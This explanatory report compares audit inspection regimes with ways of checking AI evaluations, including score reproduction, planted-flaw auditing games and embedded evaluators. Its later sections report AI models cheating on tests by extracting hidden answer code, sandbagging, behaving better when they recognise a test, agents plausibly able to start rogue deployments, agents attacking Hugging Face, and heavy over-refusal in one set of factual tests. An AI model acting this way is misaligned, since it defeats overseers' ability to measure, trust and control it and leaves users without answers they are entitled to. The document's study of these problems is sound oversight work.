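Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, used these refusals as a natural experiment, comparing foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also did less "earnings management", the use of accounting choices to make profits look better or steadier.

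The two groups showed no observable difference before inspections began, so inspection is a plausible cause, though countries that keep inspectors out may also have changed in other ways. More warnings do not prove better judgement, since an auditor who fears inspection may warn too often. The decline in earnings management is harder to explain by such caution.

Inspections seem to have changed how foreign audit firms worked in general, not only how they handled the files that inspectors might open. Auditors could have taken care only over those files, as laboratories do with samples that they know to be tests. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, looked at foreign auditors' work for clients without a US listing in 55 countries. These audits also improved after an auditor's first inspection, by more than the threat of inspection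 could explain.

Governments that have refused inspectors access may grant it under financial pressure. Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms* reports that inspectors gained access to audit firms in China and Hong Kong after Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from US stock exchanges.

The PCAOB itself answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. Under the second Trump administration, the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. In August 2026 the PCAOB reported a sharp improvement at the four largest audit firms. The share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies fell from 26 percent in the 2023 inspections to 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. At Ernst & Young it fell from 28 to 5 percent in one year.

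CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that chance would produce such a fall in the overall rate about once in 14,000 times. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 14 to 17 percent. The article's author suspects that the board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings, but admits that this is speculation because the process is secret. The firms may really have improved, but the PCAOB published a staff study explaining the previous year's smaller improvement and has published nothing similar this time.

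Outsiders can ask these questions only because the law requires the PCAOB to publish a report on every inspection of a listed company's auditor. Publication also gives firms more reason to contest a finding. They have 30 days to challenge a draft report and can then ask the SEC to review the final one before it becomes public.

### When the regulator picks the auditor

An auditor assigned to a company may know less about it and get less help from it than one the company chose. Sampling a plant's exhaust and wastewater takes about a day, but learning a large company's accounts can take much longer. A company may be slow to answer questions from an auditor it did not want.

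The Gujarat plants did not noticeably resist having auditors assigned to them. About 70 percent of the plants with assigned auditors submitted an audit each year, compared with 74 percent of the others in the first year and 64 percent in the second. But the auditors needed little inside knowledge of the plants. For more complex work, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year, so that they have time to learn.

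South Korea has tried assigning financial auditors to companies, with mixed results. Its regulators used to pick auditors only for certain companies. Bae, Choi and Kallapur (2021), in *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?*, found no evidence that these audits were better, while *The effects of auditor designation by the regulator on auditor decisions* (2020) concluded that assignment may improve quality. Under a rule introduced in 2019, a company that has chosen its own auditor for six years must accept the regulator's choice for the next three. Kim and Kim found that this rule was associated with better financial reporting, measured mainly by how much companies smoothed their earnings.

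The benefit may come from having a new auditor, whoever chooses it. Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit* describes research that attributes the benefit to replacing the auditor, not to assigning one. This fits the factory audits, where teams with no returning member found more violations. If so, forced rotation would be enough, and companies could keep choosing their auditors. But Gujarat already made plants change audit firms after three years, and false reports were still common, probably because a plant could replace one lenient auditor with another. Rotation also loses what the old auditor had learned about the client.

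Korean companies complain mostly about the price. The average audit fee for a listed company rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million in 2022, according to a survey by the companies' own association, reported in Asia Business Daily's *Auditor Designation System Undergoes Overhaul After 4 Years*. Assignment does not explain the whole increase, because the same reform set standard hours for audits, and some of the extra hours may have been overdue. But an assigned auditor has less reason to keep its fee low, because the client cannot shop around for another. Gujarat avoided this problem by fixing the fee in advance, which is easier when the plants are similar and the work is routine.

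Central payment also needs a permanent source of money. The researchers raised the money in Gujarat, but a regulator would have to use taxes or charge every plant a levy. With a levy, the plants would still pay for their audits, but none of them could reward a particular auditor.

India's Environment Audit Rules, which took effect on 29 August 2025, now provide for random assignment nationally, along with auditor registration and a code of conduct, as Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* explains. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility. The Gujarat results are encouraging for the new rules, but the plants there also had central payment, a fixed fee and back-checks.

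## Testing AI evaluators and re-running reported scores

In Gujarat, the colleges that checked an auditor's work could remeasure the same pollutant at the same chimney. Anyone who repeats an AI evaluation first has to find out exactly what the original evaluator did, because the same model can get very different scores on the same test, and published results seldom include the details that would explain why.

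### What a score depends on

In a typical AI evaluation, software gives a model a few hundred questions or tasks, known as items, and passes its answers to a grader. The score is usually the percentage of items that the model gets right. It depends on at least six things:

- the version of the model, which a company can update without changing its name, and the way the host runs it, since some hosts store a model's internal numbers less precisely to save memory
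- the prompt, meaning the instructions and any worked examples that come with them
- the tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code
- the token limit, which caps how much the model can read and write on each item (a token is a word or part of a word)
- the number of attempts
- the grader, which may be a person, a program that compares answers with a key, or a second AI model, called a judge model

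The number of attempts alone can greatly change a result. A model that solves a task 30 percent of the time has an 83 percent chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. An evaluator could honestly publish either figure, as long as they explain which one it is.

The testing software also affects scores. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which LLaMA 65B, a model Meta released in 2023, scored 63.7 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with one testing program and 48.8 percent with another.

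### Shared methods for AI evaluation

Two documents from 2026 offer guidance on these choices. In January the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, published AI 800-2, a draft guide to choosing a test, running it and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide as voluntary. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes from nine countries and the EU, completed *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which builds on the draft.

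The network tells evaluators to grade every model's answers in the same way, but does not require the same prompt for every model. A prompt that suits one model may work poorly for another, so identical prompts can make the second model look weaker than it is. To find out what a model can do, evaluators therefore need to work on elicitation, which means finding the prompts, tools and amount of computation that bring out its best performance. Two evaluators can both follow the network's guidance and still get different scores because one is better at elicitation.

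Elicitation also makes it easy to inflate a score by accident. An evaluator who tries 20 prompts and reports the best result is partly reporting luck. The network therefore recommends trying out prompts on 70 to 80 percent of the items and using the other 20 to 30 percent only for the final score. The final score is less precise because it uses fewer items. A test of 200 items leaves 40 to 60 for the final score, and if the model gets 63 percent right, the standard uncertainty is 6 to 8 percentage points, compared with 3.4 if all 200 were used.

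The network's document covers only tests that a computer grades automatically, and it does not tell evaluators how to interpret the results. It leaves out:

- tests of agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools
- attempts to break a model's safeguards
- tests of how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do
- uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with AI than without it

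These are the evaluations that matter most for judging whether a frontier model is dangerous. Some guidance is coming. The network will concentrate on agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). NIST opened a draft on uplift studies for comment in November, as announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) ("SI" apparently stands for superintelligence).

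The July document has no way to check whether evaluators follow it, but it tells them to keep full logs of what the model and grader did, along with the model version, host and all settings. A reviewer with those logs could find many kinds of error, and inventing thousands of consistent transcripts would take much more work than inventing a score.

### How often published scores disagree

*Evaluation Cards* showed that second results are rare, and they often disagree with the first. Its collection has 181 groups of results in which several organisations scored the same model on the same test with the same metric. In 94 of these groups (51.9 percent), the scores differed by more than 5 percent.

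That is a high rate of disagreement, but it describes 181 cases, not AI evaluation in general. Only 7.2 percent of all the pairs with results from more than one party exceeded the threshold. The threshold also does not account for chance. If two evaluators each drew 200 items at random from a large pool and the model could answer 63 percent of the pool, their scores would differ by more than 5 points about 30 percent of the time. Evaluators who use the same published items should agree more closely, so chance probably explains only part of the disagreement.

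Missing settings make it hard to explain the rest. *Evaluation Cards* examined 180 pairs for which both the developer and an outsider had reported scores. The outsiders gave 16.6 percent of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the developers gave none. For tests of agents, every result in the collection lacked the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent's work. Someone who gets a different score cannot tell whether the developer exaggerated or allowed the model more attempts.

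### The joint exercises

Government institutes have run tests together since November 2024. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes an exercise published in February 2025 that examined whether models that seem safe in English also follow safety rules in other languages. The third exercise, described in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, was the largest up to that point and dealt with agents in two parts.

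Singapore led the first part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models acted as agents on about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, with about 1,200 simulated tools. Two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people who spoke the languages checked the judgements. One judge model disagreed with the people in about 23 percent of cases and the other in about 28 percent. In most languages the judge models were more lenient than the people, because they missed inconsistencies that the people noticed.

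The direction of these errors matters as much as their number. Suppose an agent behaves safely in 40 percent of cases and the judge model is wrong in 23 percent of cases. If the errors are split evenly between the two directions, they cancel out and the reported score is still 40 percent. If every error labels unsafe behaviour as safe, the reported score is 63 percent. Two institutes that used the same lenient judge would report similar scores, both too high.

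In the second part, institutes from Britain, Australia and the EU tested two other models on hacking tasks from two public collections, Cybench and Intercode. They first ran a baseline with shared settings of ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each institute then changed different settings. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, reduced one model's accuracy but hardly affected the other's.

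The institutes also read the transcripts and found that the models had run into bugs in the test environment in 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed. If a model fails 50 tasks out of 100 and bugs affected 40 percent of those failures, its score without the bugs could be from 50 to 70 percent. UK AISI points out that the models could still have solved the affected tasks in other ways, so the true figure is probably nearer the lower end.

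UK AISI explains that the institutes ran these exercises to understand problems of method, not to examine the results. They were not proficiency tests, and the institutes did not present them as such. The institutes divided the work and deliberately used different settings, so nobody could have graded them against one another. There was no assigned value, and no institute had anything to lose by doing badly.

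An organiser needs this kind of study before it can run a fair proficiency test, because it cannot decide how large a deviation warrants a warning without knowing how much the results of competent evaluators vary.

### How a graded test would work

Nobody seems to have run a graded test for AI evaluators yet, but the procedure for chemical laboratories would carry over fairly directly.

1. The organiser chooses a model and freezes it. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, is the easiest choice because every evaluator can confirm that its copy is identical. The organiser also runs a few items on each evaluator's copy, much as it would check that all the bottles in a batch contain the same amount of lead.
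2. It writes a large pool of new items, keeps them private and gives each evaluator a random selection.
3. Each evaluator submits a score, an uncertainty, its settings and its full logs by a deadline, without seeing anyone else's results.
4. The organiser compares each score with the assigned value and publishes the grades under the evaluators' names.
5. An evaluator with a bad grade has to explain the cause. If it fails repeatedly, governments stop accepting its results until it has passed again.

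If the organiser of a round prescribes the prompt, tools and limits, the scores show whether evaluators can run a test correctly, and if evaluators choose these themselves, the scores also show how good they are at elicitation.

The assigned value is harder to establish in the second case. Most errors in elicitation make a model look weaker than it is, so if most evaluators do a mediocre job, their consensus will be too low and the best evaluator will get the warning. Instead of the consensus, the organiser could use the highest score it can reproduce from an evaluator's logs, after checking that the model did not cheat.

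Writing good new items and reading the logs would probably cost far more than computing. Cybench has 40 tasks, so a run with the settings of the third joint exercise uses at most 40 × 10 × 2.5 million tokens, or 1 billion. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, that is at most $2,000 per evaluator.

Evaluators would know they were being tested and could take more care than usual. A government that regularly commissions evaluations could avoid this by occasionally renaming a model it has already measured thoroughly and sending it to an evaluator.

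### When a deviation is too large

Suppose each evaluator draws its own 200 items from a common pool. The consensus is 63 percent, and one evaluator reports 71. If the luck of the draw is the only source of variation, the standard deviation of a score is

σ = √(0.63 × 0.37 / 200) = 3.41 percentage points

z = (71 − 63) / 3.41 = 2.3

This score would trigger a warning, but it is weak evidence of a problem. An honest evaluator would be this far from the consensus about 2 percent of the time, so in a round with 20 honest evaluators there is roughly a one in three chance of at least one such result.

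If each evaluator draws 2,000 items instead, σ falls to 1.08 points and z rises to 7.4. Luck can no longer explain the difference, but the evaluator may still have reported its score honestly. It may have written a better prompt, used a more lenient judge model or failed to notice that the model was cheating.

With so many items, even a 3-point difference gives a z-score of 2.8. An organiser that counted only chance variation would warn evaluators over trivial differences in method. If earlier studies show that legitimate choices of method add a standard deviation of 3 points, σ becomes √(1.08² + 3²) = 3.19, and the 8-point gap gives a z-score of 2.5 instead of 7.4. The joint exercises are useful because they give evidence of this spread, although they were too small to estimate it reliably.

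The calculation changes again if all the evaluators use the same items, because an unusually hard selection then lowers all their scores. In AI 800-3, NIST recommends statistical models that can account for differences in item difficulty. It tried them on 22 frontier models and three common tests, and found that in many cases they gave more precise uncertainty estimates than current techniques.

### Models with a planted flaw

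An AI developer can make a sample with a known answer by training a model to have a particular flaw, then ask evaluators to find the flaw. This works even for questions with no agreed scoring method, such as whether a model has a hidden aim.

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an exercise of this kind in March 2025, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes because this supposedly raised its score. They gave four teams three days to investigate the model without telling them what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data found the hidden aim, but the fourth team failed because it could only exchange messages with the model, as a customer would.

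Four teams are too few to measure how much access helps, but the result is a reason for caution about relying on outside evaluators with ordinary access. A proficiency test with planted flaws could measure the effect if it gave more teams different levels of access to the same model.

Such a test should also include models with no planted flaw, because otherwise a team could get full marks by accusing every model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team from the UK's AI Security Institute and other organisations prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed in certain conditions. A second team could not reliably tell which ones these were. Some imitated a weaker model so well that testers who saw only their answers could not detect it. Methods that examined the models' internals were more promising but raised false alarms.

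A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises naturally, because the extra training used to plant it can leave traces. Passing the test therefore shows only that an evaluator can find the kinds of flaws somebody thought to plant. Failing is still informative, because an evaluator that misses a planted flaw can offer little assurance about subtler ones.

### Running developers' tests again

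Grading evaluators shows whether they are competent, but a developer's published score may still be wrong. An outsider can download an open-weight model and measure it, just as researchers measured Volkswagen's cars. CAISI has done this with several Chinese models.

In 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NIST reports that CAISI ran the model with the developer's recommended settings and first reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions, which showed that CAISI's copy was working properly. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests, some of which are not public, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

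The reproduced score suggests that DeepSeek did not invent its results. The gap probably comes mostly from the choice of tests. A developer can pick tests its model does well on, and a model may have seen the questions from a public test during training. But CAISI also picks tests, and it belongs to a government that competes with China in AI. CAISI promises in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network of institutes. Its findings would be more convincing if an institute from a country with no stake in that competition reproduced them.

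Reproducing a developer's score before testing is sensible, but it can bias the evaluator toward that score. An evaluator that gets 80 when the developer reported 85 will look for a mistake in its setup. If it gets 85 because of a mistake that raises the score, it will stop looking. Pilot institutes avoid this bias in key comparisons by not telling a laboratory whether its anomalous result is too high or too low. An AI evaluator can reduce the bias by using one test to check the setup and different tests to judge the model, as CAISI did.

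NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes another collaboration between CAISI and UK AISI, a quick test of the Chinese model's hacking abilities in July 2026. NIST cautions that the overall estimate for Kimi K3 is less certain than those for other models because it comes from a single test with 41 tasks. If a model solves about half of 41 tasks, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly 15 percentage points either way.

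Closed models, which run only on the developer's computers, are harder to check because the evaluator needs the company's cooperation or at least a customer account. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, lists 15 reports on frontier models. It wrote 12 of them in partnership with the developers. The other three, written without company involvement, cover the Chinese model families DeepSeek and Qwen. METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies give it free access to their models.

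Independent benchmark organisations such as Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis also run the same tests on many companies' models. In December 2024 OpenAI said its o3 model had solved over 25 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. When Epoch tested the released model in April 2025, it got about 10 percent. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, a better setup or different problems. OpenAI had also changed the model before releasing it. These are all legitimate choices, but a customer who read only the first figure would have expected too much from the released model.

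### When the tested model is not the released one

Meta's Llama 4 shows how much the version tested can matter. In April 2025 Meta advertised a second-place score of 1,417 for its Maverick model on LMArena, a leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, which it mentioned only in small print, and had released a different one. The released version ranked around 32nd when LMArena tested it.

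LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made clearer how the ranked model differed from the one people could download. Testing the downloadable model revealed the problem, which recounting the votes would not have done because nobody had falsified them.

Meta had also privately tested 27 versions before the release, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of LMArena by researchers from several universities and companies. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had an independent standard uncertainty of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average, purely by luck. Requiring developers to publish every score, or to name the version before testing starts, would prevent this.

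### Letting rivals check each other

MLPerf, a set of tests run by the industry group MLCommons, measures how fast computer systems can train and run AI models. Companies submit their results together with the code that produced them, and rivals can examine the submissions and object before the results are published. Auditors examine a few submissions in more depth, including some picked at random. Companies must also pass technical checks. In one, the software sends the same query repeatedly, because a system that becomes much faster must be storing its answers instead of computing them.

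Competitors are good reviewers because they know the tricks and have a reason to look for them. Their review is easier to arrange for hardware speed than for the abilities of an unreleased AI model, which a company would not want to hand to a competitor.

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a limited version in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and published its findings that August. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one set of factual tests, while its own models answered more often but made more errors. Anthropic found that some of OpenAI's general-purpose models were more likely than its own to help with harmful requests.

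The exchange uncovered weaknesses in both companies' models, but did not check either company's published scores. Each company chose the tests, knew its own models better than the other did, and could have withdrawn at any time. Companies that expect to test each other again may also be tempted to be lenient. The reports were frank enough to suggest that this did not happen, but outsiders cannot know what the companies left out.

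### Test items that stop working once published

Unlike a water sample, an AI model can change when a test is published, because it may learn the answers to any test that appears on the internet. Suppose a model can solve 63 percent of the items it hasn't seen before, but a fifth of the test's items were in its training data and it gets all of those right. Its score becomes 0.8 × 63 + 20 = 70.4 percent, almost as high as the suspicious result of 71 in the earlier example, even if nobody cheated on purpose.

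In July 2026, NIST began a programme that tests developers' models on data it withholds from them. Bordoloi (2026) reports in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* that the first tests involve analysing images in three fields, including quantum science. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, participation is voluntary, the programme will grow in four phases, and NIST warned against reading too much into early results from so few tests.

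Secret items have drawbacks too. Outsiders cannot check whether the questions are clear or the answer key is right, so they have to trust whoever holds the items. Secrecy is also hard to maintain when testing closed models, because the evaluator has to send every item to the developer's computers. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping the items, but the evaluator will struggle to verify that it has complied.

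According to UK AISI's post from Seoul, Canada's AI institute has argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding details that could help someone misuse a model or spoil a test. The organiser of a proficiency test could publish the items after each round so that everyone could examine them, but would then have to write new ones for the next round.

### Models that exploit or recognise a test

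Even a secret test can give a false result if the model cheats. NIST distinguishes two kinds of cheating. In one, the model finds the solution, for example in an online walkthrough of a hacking task. In the other, it exploits a weakness in the automatic grader, for example by writing code that works only on the grader's own examples. The developer may not have intended either kind.

METR ran into this problem in June 2026 when it estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long human experts need, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated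 the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. An evaluator who had not read the transcripts would have reported the highest without noticing a problem. METR considered none of the figures reliable. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, but it based this partly on other test scores supplied by OpenAI, the model's developer, so the check was not fully independent.

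OpenAI also had the right to review METR's report before publication, under a confidentiality agreement. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, and that it was free to publish anything based on public information. But it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information.

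The organiser of a proficiency test could include this problem by leaving a known loophole in a few tasks, then see which evaluators notice that the model used it.

A model that detects a test and behaves better than usual, as Volkswagen's software did, is harder to deal with. Some models' written reasoning mentions that they may be being tested, which at least alerts the evaluator. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, another evaluation group, found such mentions far less often in GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning than in GPT-5.5's. The newer model may be worse at detecting tests, or it may detect them without mentioning it. The network of institutes likewise warns that the absence of such mentions does not prove that a model is unaware of a test, and describes measuring unstated awareness as an open research problem.

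The solution for cars was to measure emissions on the road. The equivalent for an AI model is to examine what it does in ordinary use, especially inside the company that built it. METR was reassured that OpenAI's own monitoring had caught the model misbehaving and that OpenAI had shared the incidents. But if a later model appeared to behave better, METR would want to know whether it had only learned to avoid detection. METR says that testing a model before release cannot establish this, and that outsiders would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

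## Reviewing AI risk reports and placing evaluators inside companies

An outsider can buy a car or download an open-weight model, but much of the evidence about a frontier model stays inside the company that built it, including training records, logs of the model's work for the company's engineers, and alarms from internal monitoring. Outsiders can ask to read this material, which amounts to expert review, or ask to work inside the company, which is closer to on-site inspection. METR has reviewed company documents since 2025. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access meant to be close to an employee's.

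### Reading a company's case for safety

Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it argues from evidence that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The first, from summer 2025, covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own initiative. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without the passages it planned to keep secret, and METR obtained more evidence in writing and in conversation. METR (2025) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low and found the redactions justified on balance.

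METR was less satisfied with some of the arguments. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so misbehaviour would be easier to catch by reading what the model writes. METR objected that a model may need only simple reasoning to pursue a bad goal or recognise a test. Opus 4 could also in theory misbehave by something like instinct, with nothing suspicious in its written reasoning, though METR thought this unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models.

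The next review covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) again agreed with the conclusion, that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but doubted the tests of the model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the aims its developers intend. The model might have recognised the tests, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. METR was more confident in the conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. There is no such public record for a model that only the company's own staff use.

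Anthropic had made five redactions in that report. In the full review, METR (2026) found that publishing the passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. METR also corrected the label on one of the four redactions Anthropic had marked as intellectual property, because the passage contained none and was only commercially sensitive. Without such checks, readers cannot tell whether a redaction is labeled correctly.

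The third review was much more critical. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. It relied partly on a survey about how staff used the model. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, because the survey sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up AI research before fully automating it. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

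The small sample matters more than the miscount because it leaves a lot of room for the opposite conclusion, as an invented example shows. If 15 randomly chosen employees all answer "no", the share of all staff who would answer "yes" could still be as high as 18 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If one of the 15 did not answer, correcting the count raises that limit only to 19 percent.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the lack of reports of the model automating any important field. A reviewer who had checked only the file would have rejected the argument without knowing whether its conclusion was true.

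### Whether the reviews changed anything

The reviews led Anthropic to change its reports. It revised its 2025 report several times during the review and prepared new versions of both 2026 reports. METR reviewed the original and the revised version each time and recommended that readers consult its review of the original, so a late correction could not remove the first version from the record. In its updated review of the R&D section, METR still concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case.

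It is harder to tell whether Anthropic changed its practices. METR had recommended that the company track incidents better, run more tests, filter training data and study more closely the models that recognise when they are being tested. A company can correct a paragraph in a week, but outsiders need repeated access to check whether it has adopted a recommendation. The reviews also came too late to delay a release. METR published its review of Opus 4.6 a month after the first version of Anthropic's report, when the model was already in public use.

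The delay was longer for the August 2026 report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated R&D. The review came out almost four months after that date, which made the warning less useful, especially since the danger is faster progress.

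### Conclusions without the evidence

METR wrote that review as part of a larger study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data and had the right to redact any of it from the published study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster.

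The reason for the redactions is plausible, since competitors would want details of how AI speeds up research. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to put it together. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they cannot examine it. METR was at least able to publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust, which they could not know if the report had left evidence out without saying so.

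A second evaluator could examine the same evidence without the evidence being made public. If both evaluators independently reached similar conclusions, outsiders would have more reason to believe them, as long as the two did not share assumptions or depend on the same company staff to explain the data.

### One report on four companies

In early 2026, METR tried a broader review, of companies instead of individual models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought (the unedited reasoning a model writes as it works). Each also supplied non-public information about what these models could do, how the company used and monitored AI, and how fast its AI capabilities were advancing.

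METR examined whether the companies' AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence by means, motive and opportunity, as in a criminal investigation. It found that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to stop it. METR expected such deployments to become considerably harder to stop within months.

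The companies had less control over this report than over earlier ones. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its secrets METR could reveal. But no company had the right to approve the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before planned publication, and METR made small changes in response to their comments.

METR acknowledges that it made concessions in return. Any company could withdraw silently before it approved the release of its information. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It avoided inviting obvious comparisons between companies, and sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It says its need for good working relationships influenced these choices.

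The right to leave silently is the most troubling concession, because it can distort the results even if everything in the report is true. Suppose five companies join, and one leaves after reading a damaging private report. The public then sees four companies with acceptable results and cannot know that a fifth took part. Nothing suggests this happened in 2026, but a reader could not tell if it had. METR planned to repeat the exercise late in the year and wants clearer standards for future disclosure.

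Some of the best evidence of what access can add comes from shorter visits. METR's *Updates* records that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents, and that a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities, which a reviewer would have been much less likely to find by reading a description of the monitoring.

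### From pledges to desks

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trained its models and the finished products. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately, in a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September. Both companies were under pressure after OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

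On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture was to attack Anthropic's newest models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has six members, who received company equipment and workspace.

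OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of the arrangements at the two companies, based on the parties' stated terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
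| Access | Roughly the tools Anthropic's own risk assessors use; staff encouraged to talk | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and many past transcripts |
| Questions | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models try to undermine oversight, and whether anyone would notice | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour |
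| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | No veto; METR may say whether a redaction was justified | Two reports, with limits on what staff say in conversation | Transluce has editorial control, but may not publish results on internal-only models |

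The terms for METR at Anthropic are the most generous. Anthropic can require redactions for such things as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it designs its models, according to the terms quoted in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). As written, this is much narrower than Anthropic's right to redact anything non-public in the study of research acceleration. The category for model design could still cover a lot, so the first reports under the new terms will be a better guide to how much Anthropic redacts than the wording is.

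### What OpenAI's evaluators can see and publish

OpenAI's agreements are narrower and shorter, each with a defined subject. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will study models during training, testing and internal use. The team will check whether training rewards models for undermining oversight, whether tests can provoke this behavior, whether it has occurred inside OpenAI, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

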